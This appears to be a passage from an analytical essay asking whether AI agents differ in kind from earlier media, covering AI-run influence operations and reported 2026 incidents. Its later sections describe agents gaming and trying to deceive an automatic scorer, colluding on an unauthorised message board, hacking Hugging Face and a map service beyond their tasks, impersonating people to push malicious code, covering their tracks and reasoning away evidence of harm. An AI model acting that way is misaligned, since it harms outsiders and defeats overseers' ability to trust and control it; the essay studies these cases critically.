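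In these cases, people chose the aims and at least the kinds of targets, while the models chose some of the tactics. There are rare exceptions, such as an agent that pressured a real software maintainer. People can also delegate more of the choice of which individuals to target. In Malaysia, a commercial operation used Claude to build software that profiled voters in all 222 constituencies from census data and millions of voter records. Claude's role was mostly programming, and the finished product was a fairly familiar kind of targeting system.

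Few of the influence operations seem to have persuaded anyone. Most of the material Anthropic found drew little or no response from real people, and the widest audiences came through state radio and television. OpenAI observed that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, and thought the likely reason was the popularity of the account that published them. These companies see only the operations they catch on their own services, sometimes before the material has had time to reach many people, so they could have missed a more successful one.

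The limits were partly technical, at least in early 2026. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model still needed substantial human direction for most steps of a campaign and could not effectively manage a network of fake personas by itself. The tests covered only one model, and developers have since released several stronger ones.

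### A forecast of coordinated personas

Some researchers expect these limits to disappear. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues forecast campaigns by "swarms" of AI agents. They define a malicious swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying what they say, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

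Employees of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 American election. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the agency's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Its human staff could write and test only a limited number of posts. A swarm of AI agents could test millions of small variations, copy the successful ones to thousands of personas and stay in an online community for years. The personas might then seem to be independent people who happened to agree, and real members of the community might change their opinions to match.

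This is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms and governments respond. The operations that Anthropic reported in 2026 had some of the features in their definition. The agent that impersonated the Iranian activist had a lasting memory and adapted to replies, and several operations ran hundreds of fake accounts. None is known to have both combined all five features and influenced a large audience.

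Even if a swarm succeeded, much of its method would be old. The Internet Research Agency also invented people who seemed to agree with one another, and paid applauders did something similar in nineteenth-century theatres. The new part of the forecast is that the personas would adapt to each community without an employee running each one.

### What the human propagandist already did

Goebbels's propaganda ministry chose its targets and adapted its tactics to how people responded. The ability to do this therefore distinguishes an AI agent from a transmitter, but not from a human propagandist.

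The better candidate for something new is the combination of wide reach and adaptation to each person. Radio carried the same message to millions of people, while canvassers could adapt to each person but talk to only one at a time. Targeted advertising came closer to doing both, but it was limited to messages that people had prepared. An AI agent can compose a different reply for each person, and copies of it can hold a very large number of conversations at once without anyone from the campaign taking part.

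The size of the change depends on how many people the campaign wants to reach. Suppose a party wants a 14-minute conversation with each of 50 million voters during the last month before an election:

50,000,000 × 14 minutes ≈ 11.7 million hours

If each canvasser works 160 hours, talking to about 50 million voters would take about 73,000 full-time canvassers, and talking to 50,000 would take 73. An ordinary local party could manage 50,000 conversations, but a national campaign would need a mass movement or an enormous payroll to hold 50 million. With AI agents, the national campaign would need computing power and some way of getting people to talk.

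Like the limit on the office supervisor's checking, this threshold depends on how many people an organisation can pay, so in Adler's terms it marks at most a superficial difference in kind. It could still matter, because anyone who estimated a small group's reach from the size of its staff would be wrong. So far, experiments have shown that AI can persuade people in individual conversations, but nobody has shown that tens of millions of voters would agree to have them.

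Human canvassers can refuse to deliver a message. When AI agents replace them, part of that check passes to the companies that make the models. Anthropic saw some operations while their organisers were still building them, which no outsider could normally do with a propaganda ministry. But the check works only while the campaign depends on that company, and an organisation that finds one compliant model can use it for every conversation. OpenAI reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the user's later status reports suggest that the campaign went ahead without it. The wider effort behind the campaign had at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on its own computers.

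## Whether AI agents have ends of their own

In nearly all the campaigns and projects described so far, a person supplied the aim. In July 2026, however, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, although nobody at OpenAI had asked for this or wanted it. Agents that do this may be pursuing an end of their own or using outrageous means to reach an end that somebody gave them.

### Assigned, derived and original ends

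An assigned end is an outcome a person told the agent to bring about, such as a booked meeting room. A derived end is something the agent pursues because it helps with the assigned one. When Room 301 turned out to be taken, the booking assistant adopted the derived end of finding a free room on another floor. An original end is an outcome the agent pursues that neither its developer nor its user set, and that doesn't serve any end they did set.

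Onlookers can easily mistake a derived end for an original one, because they may see what an agent does but not why. Suppose every ordinary room is full, and the assistant sends the building manager five messages asking for access to the directors' calendar. The manager, who knows nothing about the meeting, might conclude that the assistant is seeking more power. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives a system a reason to acquire resources and to stop people switching it off. Even an agent that resisted shutdown might therefore only be trying to finish booking the room.

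One way to find out whether an agent has an end of its own is to remove the end it was assigned. If the messages to the manager stop after the employee cancels her meeting, access to the calendar was only a means. If they continue, access may have become an end, but the messages may also be a leftover habit, like the language model's habit of picking up useless keys in a maze.

Training can produce ends that are harder to classify. Suppose developers want working code and reward a model whenever its code passes an automatic test. The model could learn to pursue either working code or a pass, and nobody can tell which as long as only working code passes. If a faulty test rejects every correct answer, a model that pursues working code will report the fault, while one that pursues a pass will try to fool the test. Nobody set the end of passing by trickery, and it doesn't serve what the developers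 wanted. By the definition above, it is an original end, even though training caused it.

### What philosophers require of an agent

Some philosophers would say that software cannot have ends of its own because it isn't an agent. Others require much less of an agent. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders asked only that a system be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it and its surroundings affect each other. It is autonomous if it can change its state without being triggered from outside, a much weaker requirement than working unattended for hours. It is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it acts. The Morris worm was interactive and autonomous but not adaptable, since nothing it met could change its rules.

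Floridi and Sanders added that the answer depends on how closely one looks. One of their examples is a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses. It seems to have fixed habits to somebody who watches a single game, but to improve if they watch a whole tournament. A programmer who reads the code sees a fixed rule for updating the machine's moves. Similarly, the booking assistant adapts if one watches it recover from an error, but not if one looks only at its weights.

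This definition is broad enough to include a recommender system, if one counts the routine updating of its model, so it can't show that AI agents are new. Floridi and Sanders mainly wanted to distinguish being the source of a harmful action from being morally responsible for it. The criminologists Lemieux and Abouzeid adopt this distinction in *Deviant Machines* (2026), their study of the 2026 incidents. Floridi has since described AI as "agency without intelligence", meaning that engineers have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent.

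*Defining Agency* (2009), by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, defines an agent as an individual that keeps itself in existence and actively regulates its interactions with its surroundings according to its own norms. A bacterium that swims towards sugar qualifies. Swimming the wrong way is bad for the bacterium itself because it starves, whereas a thermostat's failure to keep a room warm is bad only for the people in the room.

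The booking assistant fails this test in the same way as the thermostat. Its run ends whether or not it has found a room, and its owner pays for the electricity either way. An agent that had to earn money to pay for its own computing would come closer to passing. Companies are already in a similar position, since they cease to exist if they can't pay their bills. The account is demanding, but it explains that an end could be an agent's own if it mattered to the agent's survival and not only to its owner.

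Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024) that systems trained by reinforcement learning can meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. He thinks those that use a model of their environment to look ahead may even act for reasons. Leonard Dung proposes in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that we replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent with a profile of how goal-directed and autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it plans, and whether it acts for reasons.

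The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton also use profiles. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) lists seven capacities, including representing one's surroundings, choosing between actions by their expected value, and learning when results differ from expectations. They call the seven together a "functional kind", which is close to Boyd's idea of a cluster of properties that support one another. A sponge larva looking for a place on a reef and a robot vacuum cleaner both have low profiles. Current AI agents have higher ones, but people still set most of their goals, and the agents can choose only sub-goals and plans. Humans and other animals can also change their final goals.

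The most direct reply to Harari is *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025), by Anoush Margaryan, a professor of digitalisation at Copenhagen Business School. She calls his claim erroneous and argues that people act and AI is one of the tools they use. She requires an agent to have forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity, which she says machines are not currently capable of. Her list closely matches one by the psychologist Albert Bandura, who used self-reactiveness to mean regulating one's behaviour by one's own standards, and self-reflectiveness to mean examining one's own thoughts and motives.

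A current AI agent's results on these requirements are mixed:

| Requirement | Does a current AI agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| Interactivity | Yes |
| Autonomy, in Floridi and Sanders's sense | Yes, once a run has started |
| Adaptability | Yes, through its context, though its weights stay the same |
| Keeping itself in existence | No |
| Norms that come from its own needs | No |
| Forethought | Yes, if making and following plans is enough |
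| Intentionality | Only if having a goal that predicts its behaviour is enough |
| Regulating itself by standards | Partly, since it refuses some requests |
| Reflecting on its own aims | It can write such reflections, but they don't reliably change what it does |

Margaryan would probably reject several of these answers. She could say that a plan in a language model's output is no more forethought than a plan printed in a book, but an AI agent can change its plan when a room turns out to be taken. If she means that forethought has to be conscious, there is no evidence that AI agents have any, and Harari would agree with her.

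She also argues that AI "should remain firmly under human control". One can accept this recommendation without accepting that AI already behaves like a tool. People who worry that agents escape control usually also want humans to keep control.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It asked each agent to use one specified flaw in a practice program to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. Some exercises had no solution because the specified flaw was unusable, but their designers had not realised this.

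METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining the messages and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote in their reasoning. Statements about what an agent believed or wanted are based on that written reasoning.

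METR found that, within hours of the message board's creation, the agents on it had worked out how to produce their flags. They didn't submit them, because they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. They entered Hugging Face hoping to find records of other runs that would show them. The first reports had suggested that the agents wanted the answers. The Decoder, for example, described OpenAI's account as one of agents breaking in to steal solutions.

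OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents expected, so the flags the agents already had would have passed. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage. She was surprised by "how obsessively and in how much detail they think about the scorer".

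The agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, and they wanted to learn about the scorer to get a passing score. Those are derived ends. But OpenAI had asked the agents to exploit a particular flaw, and faking a pass didn't help with that. If the flaw was unusable, the honest way to serve OpenAI's purpose was to say so. So the agents were pursuing an end close to the assigned one but different from it, like the model that learns to pursue a pass.

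Some agents did things that would not have earned them a pass. METR describes agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own exercise, because the results would help the others. Agents acting as recruiters looked for candidates with little budget left. One recruiter told an agent that it had already lost its chance of a score, so it would give up nothing by volunteering, while the experiment might save hundreds of others.

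Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. METR attributes their decision to a belief that the research would be useful and to a general inclination to help their "peers", an end nobody had assigned them.

### The tests at the AI Security Institute

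The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found similar behaviour later the same month. It ran a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times with seven models, usually asking the agents to find a protected piece of data. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to find out what the models could do.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 uninstructed actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of that model's 43 runs (about 21 per cent). The other two came from 1 of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3 per cent).

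In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It posed as several invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

According to AISI, the agent did all this "to complete the task it had been set". Nobody had told it to deceive people, or not to. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. That explains only part of the behaviour, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly and still went outside the challenge.

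### Reasoning that favours the task

During the attack on the project, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. If it had been honestly mistaken, the incident would be weak evidence about its ends. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested for AISI whether it was mistaken by replaying the situation in a simulation with no internet connection.

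When an agent's record grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. The researchers stopped the run just before the agent submitted its code and added as many as 16 statements to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When they then asked the agent directly about the attack, Mythos 5 usually answered, with about four statements added, that it would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when they let it continue instead, it went on attacking in every run, even with all 16 statements.

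In another version, the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues are right to find this concerning, but the drop from 25 runs to 3 is just as informative. An instruction stopped most of the attacks, whereas facts about harm had not reduced them at all. An agent with an independent end of harming the maintainer, or of attacking software projects in general, would have had no reason to comply so readily.

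The researchers also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. Sometimes it argued that the stranger couldn't be real because no legitimate exercise would involve attacking a real stranger. That assumes the attack was part of the exercise, which was the point in question. In some answers it treated dates in 2026, the current year, as a sign of a fictional future.

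All of these bad arguments supported the conclusion that allowed the agent to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task, though they say this is hard to establish. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer such arguments, so a simple lack of ability doesn't explain them.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about four other incidents, in which Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises that should have had no internet access. When researchers showed Mythos 5 the evidence from one incident piece by piece, without the task, it was much more likely to recognise a real system than it had been during the exercise. Anthropic had said in July its models apparently believed they were in a simulation, but later withdrew that claim because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about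 themselves.

Anthropic found no evidence "of goals beyond the assigned task". The company has an interest in that finding, since customers will find an over-eager product less alarming than one with plans of its own. But it also published the record of the worst incident and described its own model's behaviour as misaligned, so it made little effort to present the affair favourably. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

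Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 other simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 1 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. The newer Anthropic models also suspected more often that they were being tested, which could account for some or all of the improvement. GPT-6 Astra's figure is uncertain too, because in 89 per cent of runs it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated.

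### A question about a zoo

All these agents were doing hacking exercises, so their hacking is less surprising than a case that researchers who call themselves Swarmchasers found on a cloud platform run by the Chinese company Tencent. According to a Bloomberg column that Mint republished, agents there were trying to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. When a map service blocked automated visitors, the agents tried to get around the block and probed protected systems. The researchers found no sign that the agents got into anything private.

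A *New York Times* reporter then questioned the agents, which replied that they were trying to answer users' questions as accurately as possible. Anthropic's retraction is a good reason not to rely on such a reply, but nothing else in this case suggests that the agents had a different end. Tencent said that the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models, so here too the agents may have been trying to score well.

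In the same column, Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the researchers, says that if she asks an agent for her bank balance and forgets to give it her login details, it shouldn't hack into the bank. Getting the balance would be the assigned end and breaking in a derived one, but she would still have every reason to be horrified.

### Too much zeal or something learned

Many people read these incidents as agents pursuing a task too zealously. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the OpenAI agent had not "gone rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, adding that it did so by cheating. He said this before METR published its findings about the scorer.

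Lemieux and Abouzeid support this reading with a theory about people. In 1938 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that when a society stresses a goal more than the permitted ways of reaching it, some people turn to forbidden ways, a response he called innovation. In each group of incidents that Lemieux and Abouzeid studied, an agent had a goal, found the permitted route blocked and took another that was available. But they warn that the evidence of what agents did is much better than the evidence of why they did it. Merton's theory describes the agents' situation, and it would fit just as well if they had learned their goal in training.

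The other reading is that training gave the agents aims that differ from their assigned ones. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They call their evidence indirect because they had no access to the training. Anthropic, which did have access, found no single cause. Examples of biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which counts against the idea that training directly rewarded such reasoning.

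These readings overlap more than they seem to, because zeal can itself be something a model learns. A simple sum shows how. Suppose an agent behaves as if it gave each option a value:

value = chance of finishing the task − w × expected harm

Suppose an agent values an action at its chance of finishing the task minus w times the expected harm, where w is the weight it gives to harm. An attack would raise the chance of finishing from 0.1 to 0.4, with an expected harm of 0.5. If w is 1, attacking is worth 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and holding back is worth 0.1, so the agent holds back. If w is 0.2, attacking is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the agent attacks. Anthropic calls this sort of failing recklessness. Biased reasoning can also lead an agent with a w of 1 to attack. If it persuades itself that the victim is simulated, its estimate of the expected harm falls to zero and attacking is worth 0.4.

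In both cases the agent is still pursuing its assigned end, but it gives the wrong weight to everything else that the developers and users care about. This fits AISI's tests, Anthropic's incidents and the zoo reasonably well. It also explains why an explicit order not to attack usually worked, because attacking would then mean failing at the task.

It fits the Hugging Face attack less well. The agents knew their exercise was impossible and worked for days to fake a pass, so they were no longer pursuing the assigned end, however the weights are set. If they had thought a high score was what OpenAI really wanted, they would have had no need to hide how they got it. The better explanation seems to be that they had learned the end of satisfying the scorer from many automatically scored exercises.

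Helping the other agents is the strongest candidate for an original end. For most agents it could have been a derived end, because a trick that fooled the scorer would have worked for all of them. That doesn't explain why agents with almost no budget left volunteered to help when they could expect little benefit themselves. They may have been acting on the general helpfulness that developers train into models, or on patterns of teamwork learned from human writing. METR also notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If cooperation raised their scores there, training would have strengthened it. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so this remains a guess.

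Experiments could test whether an AI agent has ends of its own. Researchers could set up a case where an agent has finished its task and has nothing further to gain, and then have another agent, which is scored differently, ask it for help. If the first agent repeatedly broke rules to help, it would be hard to explain its behavior by an end it got from others.

### Human ends have outside causes too

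A defender of the tool thesis could grant all this and still say that an end acquired in training belongs to the developer, not the agent. The obvious objection is that people don't create their ends from nothing either, so if an outside cause prevents an end from being one's own, nobody has ends of their own. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar, and parents, teachers and advertisers supplied many of their other ends.

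People, like models, can have ends that differ from what the process that shaped them selected for. Natural selection favoured traits that led to more descendants, yet people who enjoy sex use contraception. Few would say that their enjoyment is not their own because selection favoured reproduction.

Whether someone deliberately shaped an end doesn't seem to settle whose end it is. Parents who make a child practise the piano every day for ten years act deliberately, but the adult who loves playing still has an end of her own. The same reasoning applies to the objection that models differ from evolved creatures because developers train them deliberately, whereas evolution intends nothing.

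A better reply is that people can question their ends and give them up. The pianist can ask herself whether she still wants to play, and stop if she doesn't. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a person has desires about her own desires. He contrasted a drug addict who hates his craving with a "wanton", who acts on whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which one that is. Frankfurt thought that animals and very young children were wantons.

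On the evidence so far, AI agents are closer to wantons. Mythos 5 could state that its attack would harm a real person, but this judgement didn't affect what it did next. A single lapse would prove little, since people also act against their better judgement. But a smoker who thinks they shouldn't smoke sometimes acts on that judgement, while the agent didn't act on its own in any of 25 runs until an instruction backed it up. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests like those in the propaganda cases, so Claude's refusals show only that it can put its developer's ends above its user's, not that it takes a position of its own.

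Frankfurt's standard matters more for deciding whether to praise or blame an agent than for predicting what it will do, because a wanton's desires are still real. A sales manager who pays bonuses has to watch for invented sales whether or not the staff have reflected on their desire for money. For the same reason, a company that trains agents on automatic scores has to watch for faked passing results.

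## The case that AI belongs with earlier media and institutions

If managing AI agents is much like managing sales staff, AI may be less new than Harari claims. Some scholars go further and argue that AI as a whole belongs with older media and institutions. The best-known case for this view is "Large AI models are cultural and social technologies", published in *Science* in 2025 by the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. They think it is a basic mistake to discuss large models as intelligent agents.

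"Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies" compares large models with two older groups of inventions. Cultural technologies, such as writing, print and internet search, let people use what others have learned. Social technologies, such as markets and bureaucracies, process information to coordinate many people.

Proponents of this view argue that because developers train models on enormous amounts of text that people wrote, a model gives its users access to other people's knowledge, much as a library does. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training. Unlike a library, a model can also rework this text, for instance by condensing ornate prose into plain language.

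Farrell and colleagues argue that a language model is a lossy summary of human writing, much as a market price is a lossy summary of economic information. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and factories around the world use less of it, though their managers may never hear about the mine. The price is lossy because nobody can work backwards from it to the closed mine. Government statistics are lossy too, and what they omit can matter. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where a financial crisis was building up.

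People also tend to mistake such systems for agents, as when they talk about what "the market" wants. Farrell and colleagues trace this habit to storytelling, which has always used invented characters to pass on information, and they call chatbots the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit. By their definition, a real intelligent agent perceives a changing world and acts on it, builds new models of it, revises them as evidence comes in, and devises new goals. They argue that large models only sample and generate text, and that making the models bigger won't change that. They therefore think large models should be compared with print, markets and bureaucracies.

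Farrell and colleagues call large models a new kind of cultural and social technology. They expect the comparison with print and markets to raise people's estimates of AI's effects, because both helped to transform whole societies. The comparison also suggests looking at whether AI will make life more uniform. The sociologist Max Weber feared that markets and bureaucracies would do this, while John Stuart Mill thought that trade would expose people to other ways of living. Large models are most accurate about whatever is common in their training data, which might make life more uniform, as Weber feared, but people could also set up models with different perspectives to argue with one another.

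But the comparison leaves open whether AI systems are agents. Companies, unlike markets, have procedures for adopting aims, and some organisations may be agents in their own right, as List and Pettit argue. An AI agent given an objective resembles a company more than a market.

### Who gains from a summary

Farrell and Shalizi developed the social half of the argument in May 2026. They use the term "coarse-graining" for any description that keeps some features of a complicated thing and drops the rest. Prices, census categories and language models are coarse-grainings. For each, they recommend asking what it drops and who wins or loses as a result.

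One of their examples, taken from the historian William Cronon, is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers could trade it without inspecting it. Suppose wheat that scores 60 or more for quality sells for $1.00 a bushel, and anything lower sells for 80 cents. The owner of a grain elevator, a large storehouse, buys 1,000 bushels scoring 70 for $1,000 and 1,000 bushels scoring 50 for $800. He mixes them into 2,000 bushels scoring 60 and sells the lot for $2,000. The extra $200 comes from differences in quality that the grades ignore. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how a system that looked so technical was robbing them.

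Farrell and Shalizi expect similar disputes over AI. For example, officials could use a language model to summarise thousands of public comments on a proposed rule. Such models are good at finding widely shared opinions, but they may well miss the one letter about a problem nobody else had raised, which could be the most useful.

They also doubt Harari's 2018 suggestion that AI will simply strengthen dictatorships. A dictatorship punishes people for dissent, so it has few records from which a model could learn to predict dissent. If national leaders judged provincial officials by AI-written reports, the officials would find ways to get flattering documents into the model's sources.

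For anyone studying an AI system in a ministry, these are better questions than whether it has a mind. But they don't settle whether AI agents are agents. The elevator owner was certainly an agent, and he made his money with a coarse-graining. Every agent, including people and other animals, acts on a simplified picture of the world, so a system can be both a lossy summary and an agent.

### Agents that learn from results

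In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues wrote that large language models, like library card catalogues, were not intelligent agents. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not become one, since human brains do.

Their description of training was already incomplete when they wrote it. They mention the workers who rate a model's answers, but not the automatic checks that companies had also begun to use. When training rewards a model for writing programs that pass a test, what the model learns is not a summary of anything people wrote. But people did write the test, and the model starts from methods it learned from human text, so the claim that models summarize human writing remains partly true.

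The argument is even harder to sustain when a model runs as an agent. An agent uses tools to get information about its surroundings and to act on them. Arghal's team reconstructed a rough map of a maze from a model's internal activity, which suggests that models can represent their surroundings. Models are less good at revising those representations. Mythos 5, for example, explained away evidence that its victim was a real person, apparently because accepting it would have meant stopping. Agents constantly devise sub-goals, but the strongest candidate for a new final goal is helping one another, as OpenAI's agents did, and even that may not have been a final goal.

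An AI agent in 2026 meets part of the standard that Farrell and colleagues set for intelligent agents. The comparison with a card catalogue no longer fits, because an agent has posed as several people to get a change approved.

Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025) suggests a possible reply. It quotes a 2010 essay in which Shalizi described markets and bureaucracies as vast, inhuman systems with an "implacable drive" to expand. He avoided the words "agenda" and "purpose" because he thought they made these systems sound too human. A market can keep producing carbon emissions that nobody wants without having a goal. The attack on Hugging Face might then resemble a stock exchange panic, with hundreds of programs each reacting to a score.

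But in a traditional stock market, people make each decision to sell, even in a panic that nobody planned. At OpenAI, the programs also made the decisions, including which volunteers to recruit and which experiments to run.

### AI as normal technology

Farrell was responding to two opposing papers from April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others, describes a future in which companies use AI to speed up AI research until the systems surpass human intelligence and begin to escape control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such a sudden change is unlikely. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they don't mean minor.

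They make three separate claims:

- Description: AI today is a tool, not something like a separate species.
- Prediction: it will transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations adapt slowly.
- Prescription: governments should treat it as a tool that people can keep under control, and should make society more resilient to shocks of many kinds instead of taking drastic measures against one.

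Their main precedent for the prediction is the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains took nearly forty years, because owners had to redesign whole buildings and reorganise the work inside them. Farrell repeats another of their examples, air traffic control, which still relies partly on mid-twentieth-century technology.

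Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary controls to be enough, partly because engineers already have many ways to restrain a machine they don't fully trust. They can limit its access to what the task requires, monitor it, keep records for auditors and build in automatic cut-offs, like those that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. None of these controls depends on the model having good aims. Businesses also have a reason to use them, because a badly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. If an assistant took instructions like "get me a room, whatever it takes" literally, it would cause problems in office work long before anyone let it run a hospital.

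Trials of this kind can miss rare failures, however. An agent that breaks the rules in 0.3 per cent of its runs still has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 trials without breaking any:

0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05

If customers then ran it a million times a day, it would break the rules about 3,000 times a day. It might also behave worse once the tasks became harder or more important.

### Slow change and human-computer teams

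Alexander replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were already adopting AI quickly, even in sensitive work such as medicine. He also doubted that existing methods could control systems much more capable than the people supervising them. Another critic added in 2026 that slow adoption is evidence about institutions rather than the technology they are adopting. The telegraph supports this point, since it took decades to spread but let messages travel without a messenger from the beginning.

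The 2026 critic also objects to Narayanan and Kapoor comparing AI working alone with people who use AI, because every improvement in AI then also counts as an improvement in what people can do. The critic thinks the history of chess shows the flaw in this comparison. After Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he championed teams of one person and one computer, which he believed would beat any computer playing alone. By about 2013, according to the critic, the person no longer added anything.

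In their original paper, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that in forecasting, unlike in chess, a trained team with fairly simple software can already reach nearly the maximum possible accuracy. The critic cites a projection that AI will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. In the experiments where AI beat elite debaters and professional canvassers at persuasion, participants changed their opinions or gave away part of a £1 bonus. These results bear closely on the prediction but don't refute it, because neither act was clearly against the participants' interests.

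On self-improving AI, the two authors answer that the main bottlenecks lie outside the technology. For instance, a better model cannot make patients in a clinical trial recover sooner. They also stress that they never meant to suggest AI would have little effect, because powerful technologies from cars to social media have always had effects that nobody could work out from the technology alone.

Later in 2025 they wrote a joint article with some of the *AI 2027* authors for the magazine *Asterisk*. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", roughly a system that can do almost everything people can. They also agreed that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about what will happen, and above all about when such a system will exist.

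The incidents of 2026 offer evidence for both sides. OpenAI's and AISI's agents attacked outsiders during testing, so a failure in a trial can do harm before any customer can reject the product. But ordinary controls helped. An explicit instruction stopped most of the attacks in AISI's simulation, and the maintainer of the open-source project turned down the malicious code.

Even if ordinary controls are enough, AI agents could still differ in kind from earlier technologies. Farmers control bulls with fences and nose rings, though a bull is a different kind of thing from a plough.

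Farrell accepts neither side's account. He borrows Shalizi's idea that the Singularity, the moment when technology remakes human life beyond recognition, was the Industrial Revolution. Shalizi wrote that it was over by the end of 1918, but Farrell argues it is still going on. He also argues that normal technologies spread slowly because people have to fight over who will benefit from them, and some of those fights are about law.

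### Libel, defective products and tigers

Societies gradually built institutions to limit the damage that earlier technologies did. Farrell and colleagues list editors, peer review and libel law for print, and deposit insurance and financial regulators among those for markets and governments. People had to create these institutions and constantly revise them. If AI belongs with print and markets, similar institutions should also work for AI after some revision.

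An editor can read a story before it is published. Similarly, a person can approve each action an AI agent proposes, like the office supervisor who could check only 960 actions a day.

Libel law has not always required an intent to defame. In 1908 an English newspaper printed a humorous sketch about an invented churchwarden called Artemus Jones. A barrister of that name sued. The publishers said they had not meant him, but he won, and the House of Lords upheld the award in 1909. It was enough that they had published the words and that readers took them to refer to him.

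American law depends more on the publisher's state of mind, which makes it harder to apply to AI. In 2023 ChatGPT, summarizing a lawsuit for a journalist, falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in a Georgia court in 2025. The judge noted that the journalist had not believed the claim and that OpenAI warned users about mistakes, and she found no evidence that the company had been legally at fault. Nobody at OpenAI read the sentence about Walters before the journalist did, whereas Franklin could have read the Barbados handbill before he printed it.

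Product liability fits AI better because it often depends on whether a product was defective, not whether anyone was careless. A new European directive, which covers products sold from December 2026, explicitly includes software. It requires courts judging whether a product is defective to consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold. But the directive covers injuries and property damage, not harm to reputation, so it would not have helped Walters.

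The law also has old rules that hold people responsible for harm they never chose. English courts have long held the keeper of a tiger liable for what it does, however careful the keeper was. Employers have to pay for many of the wrongs their employees commit at work.

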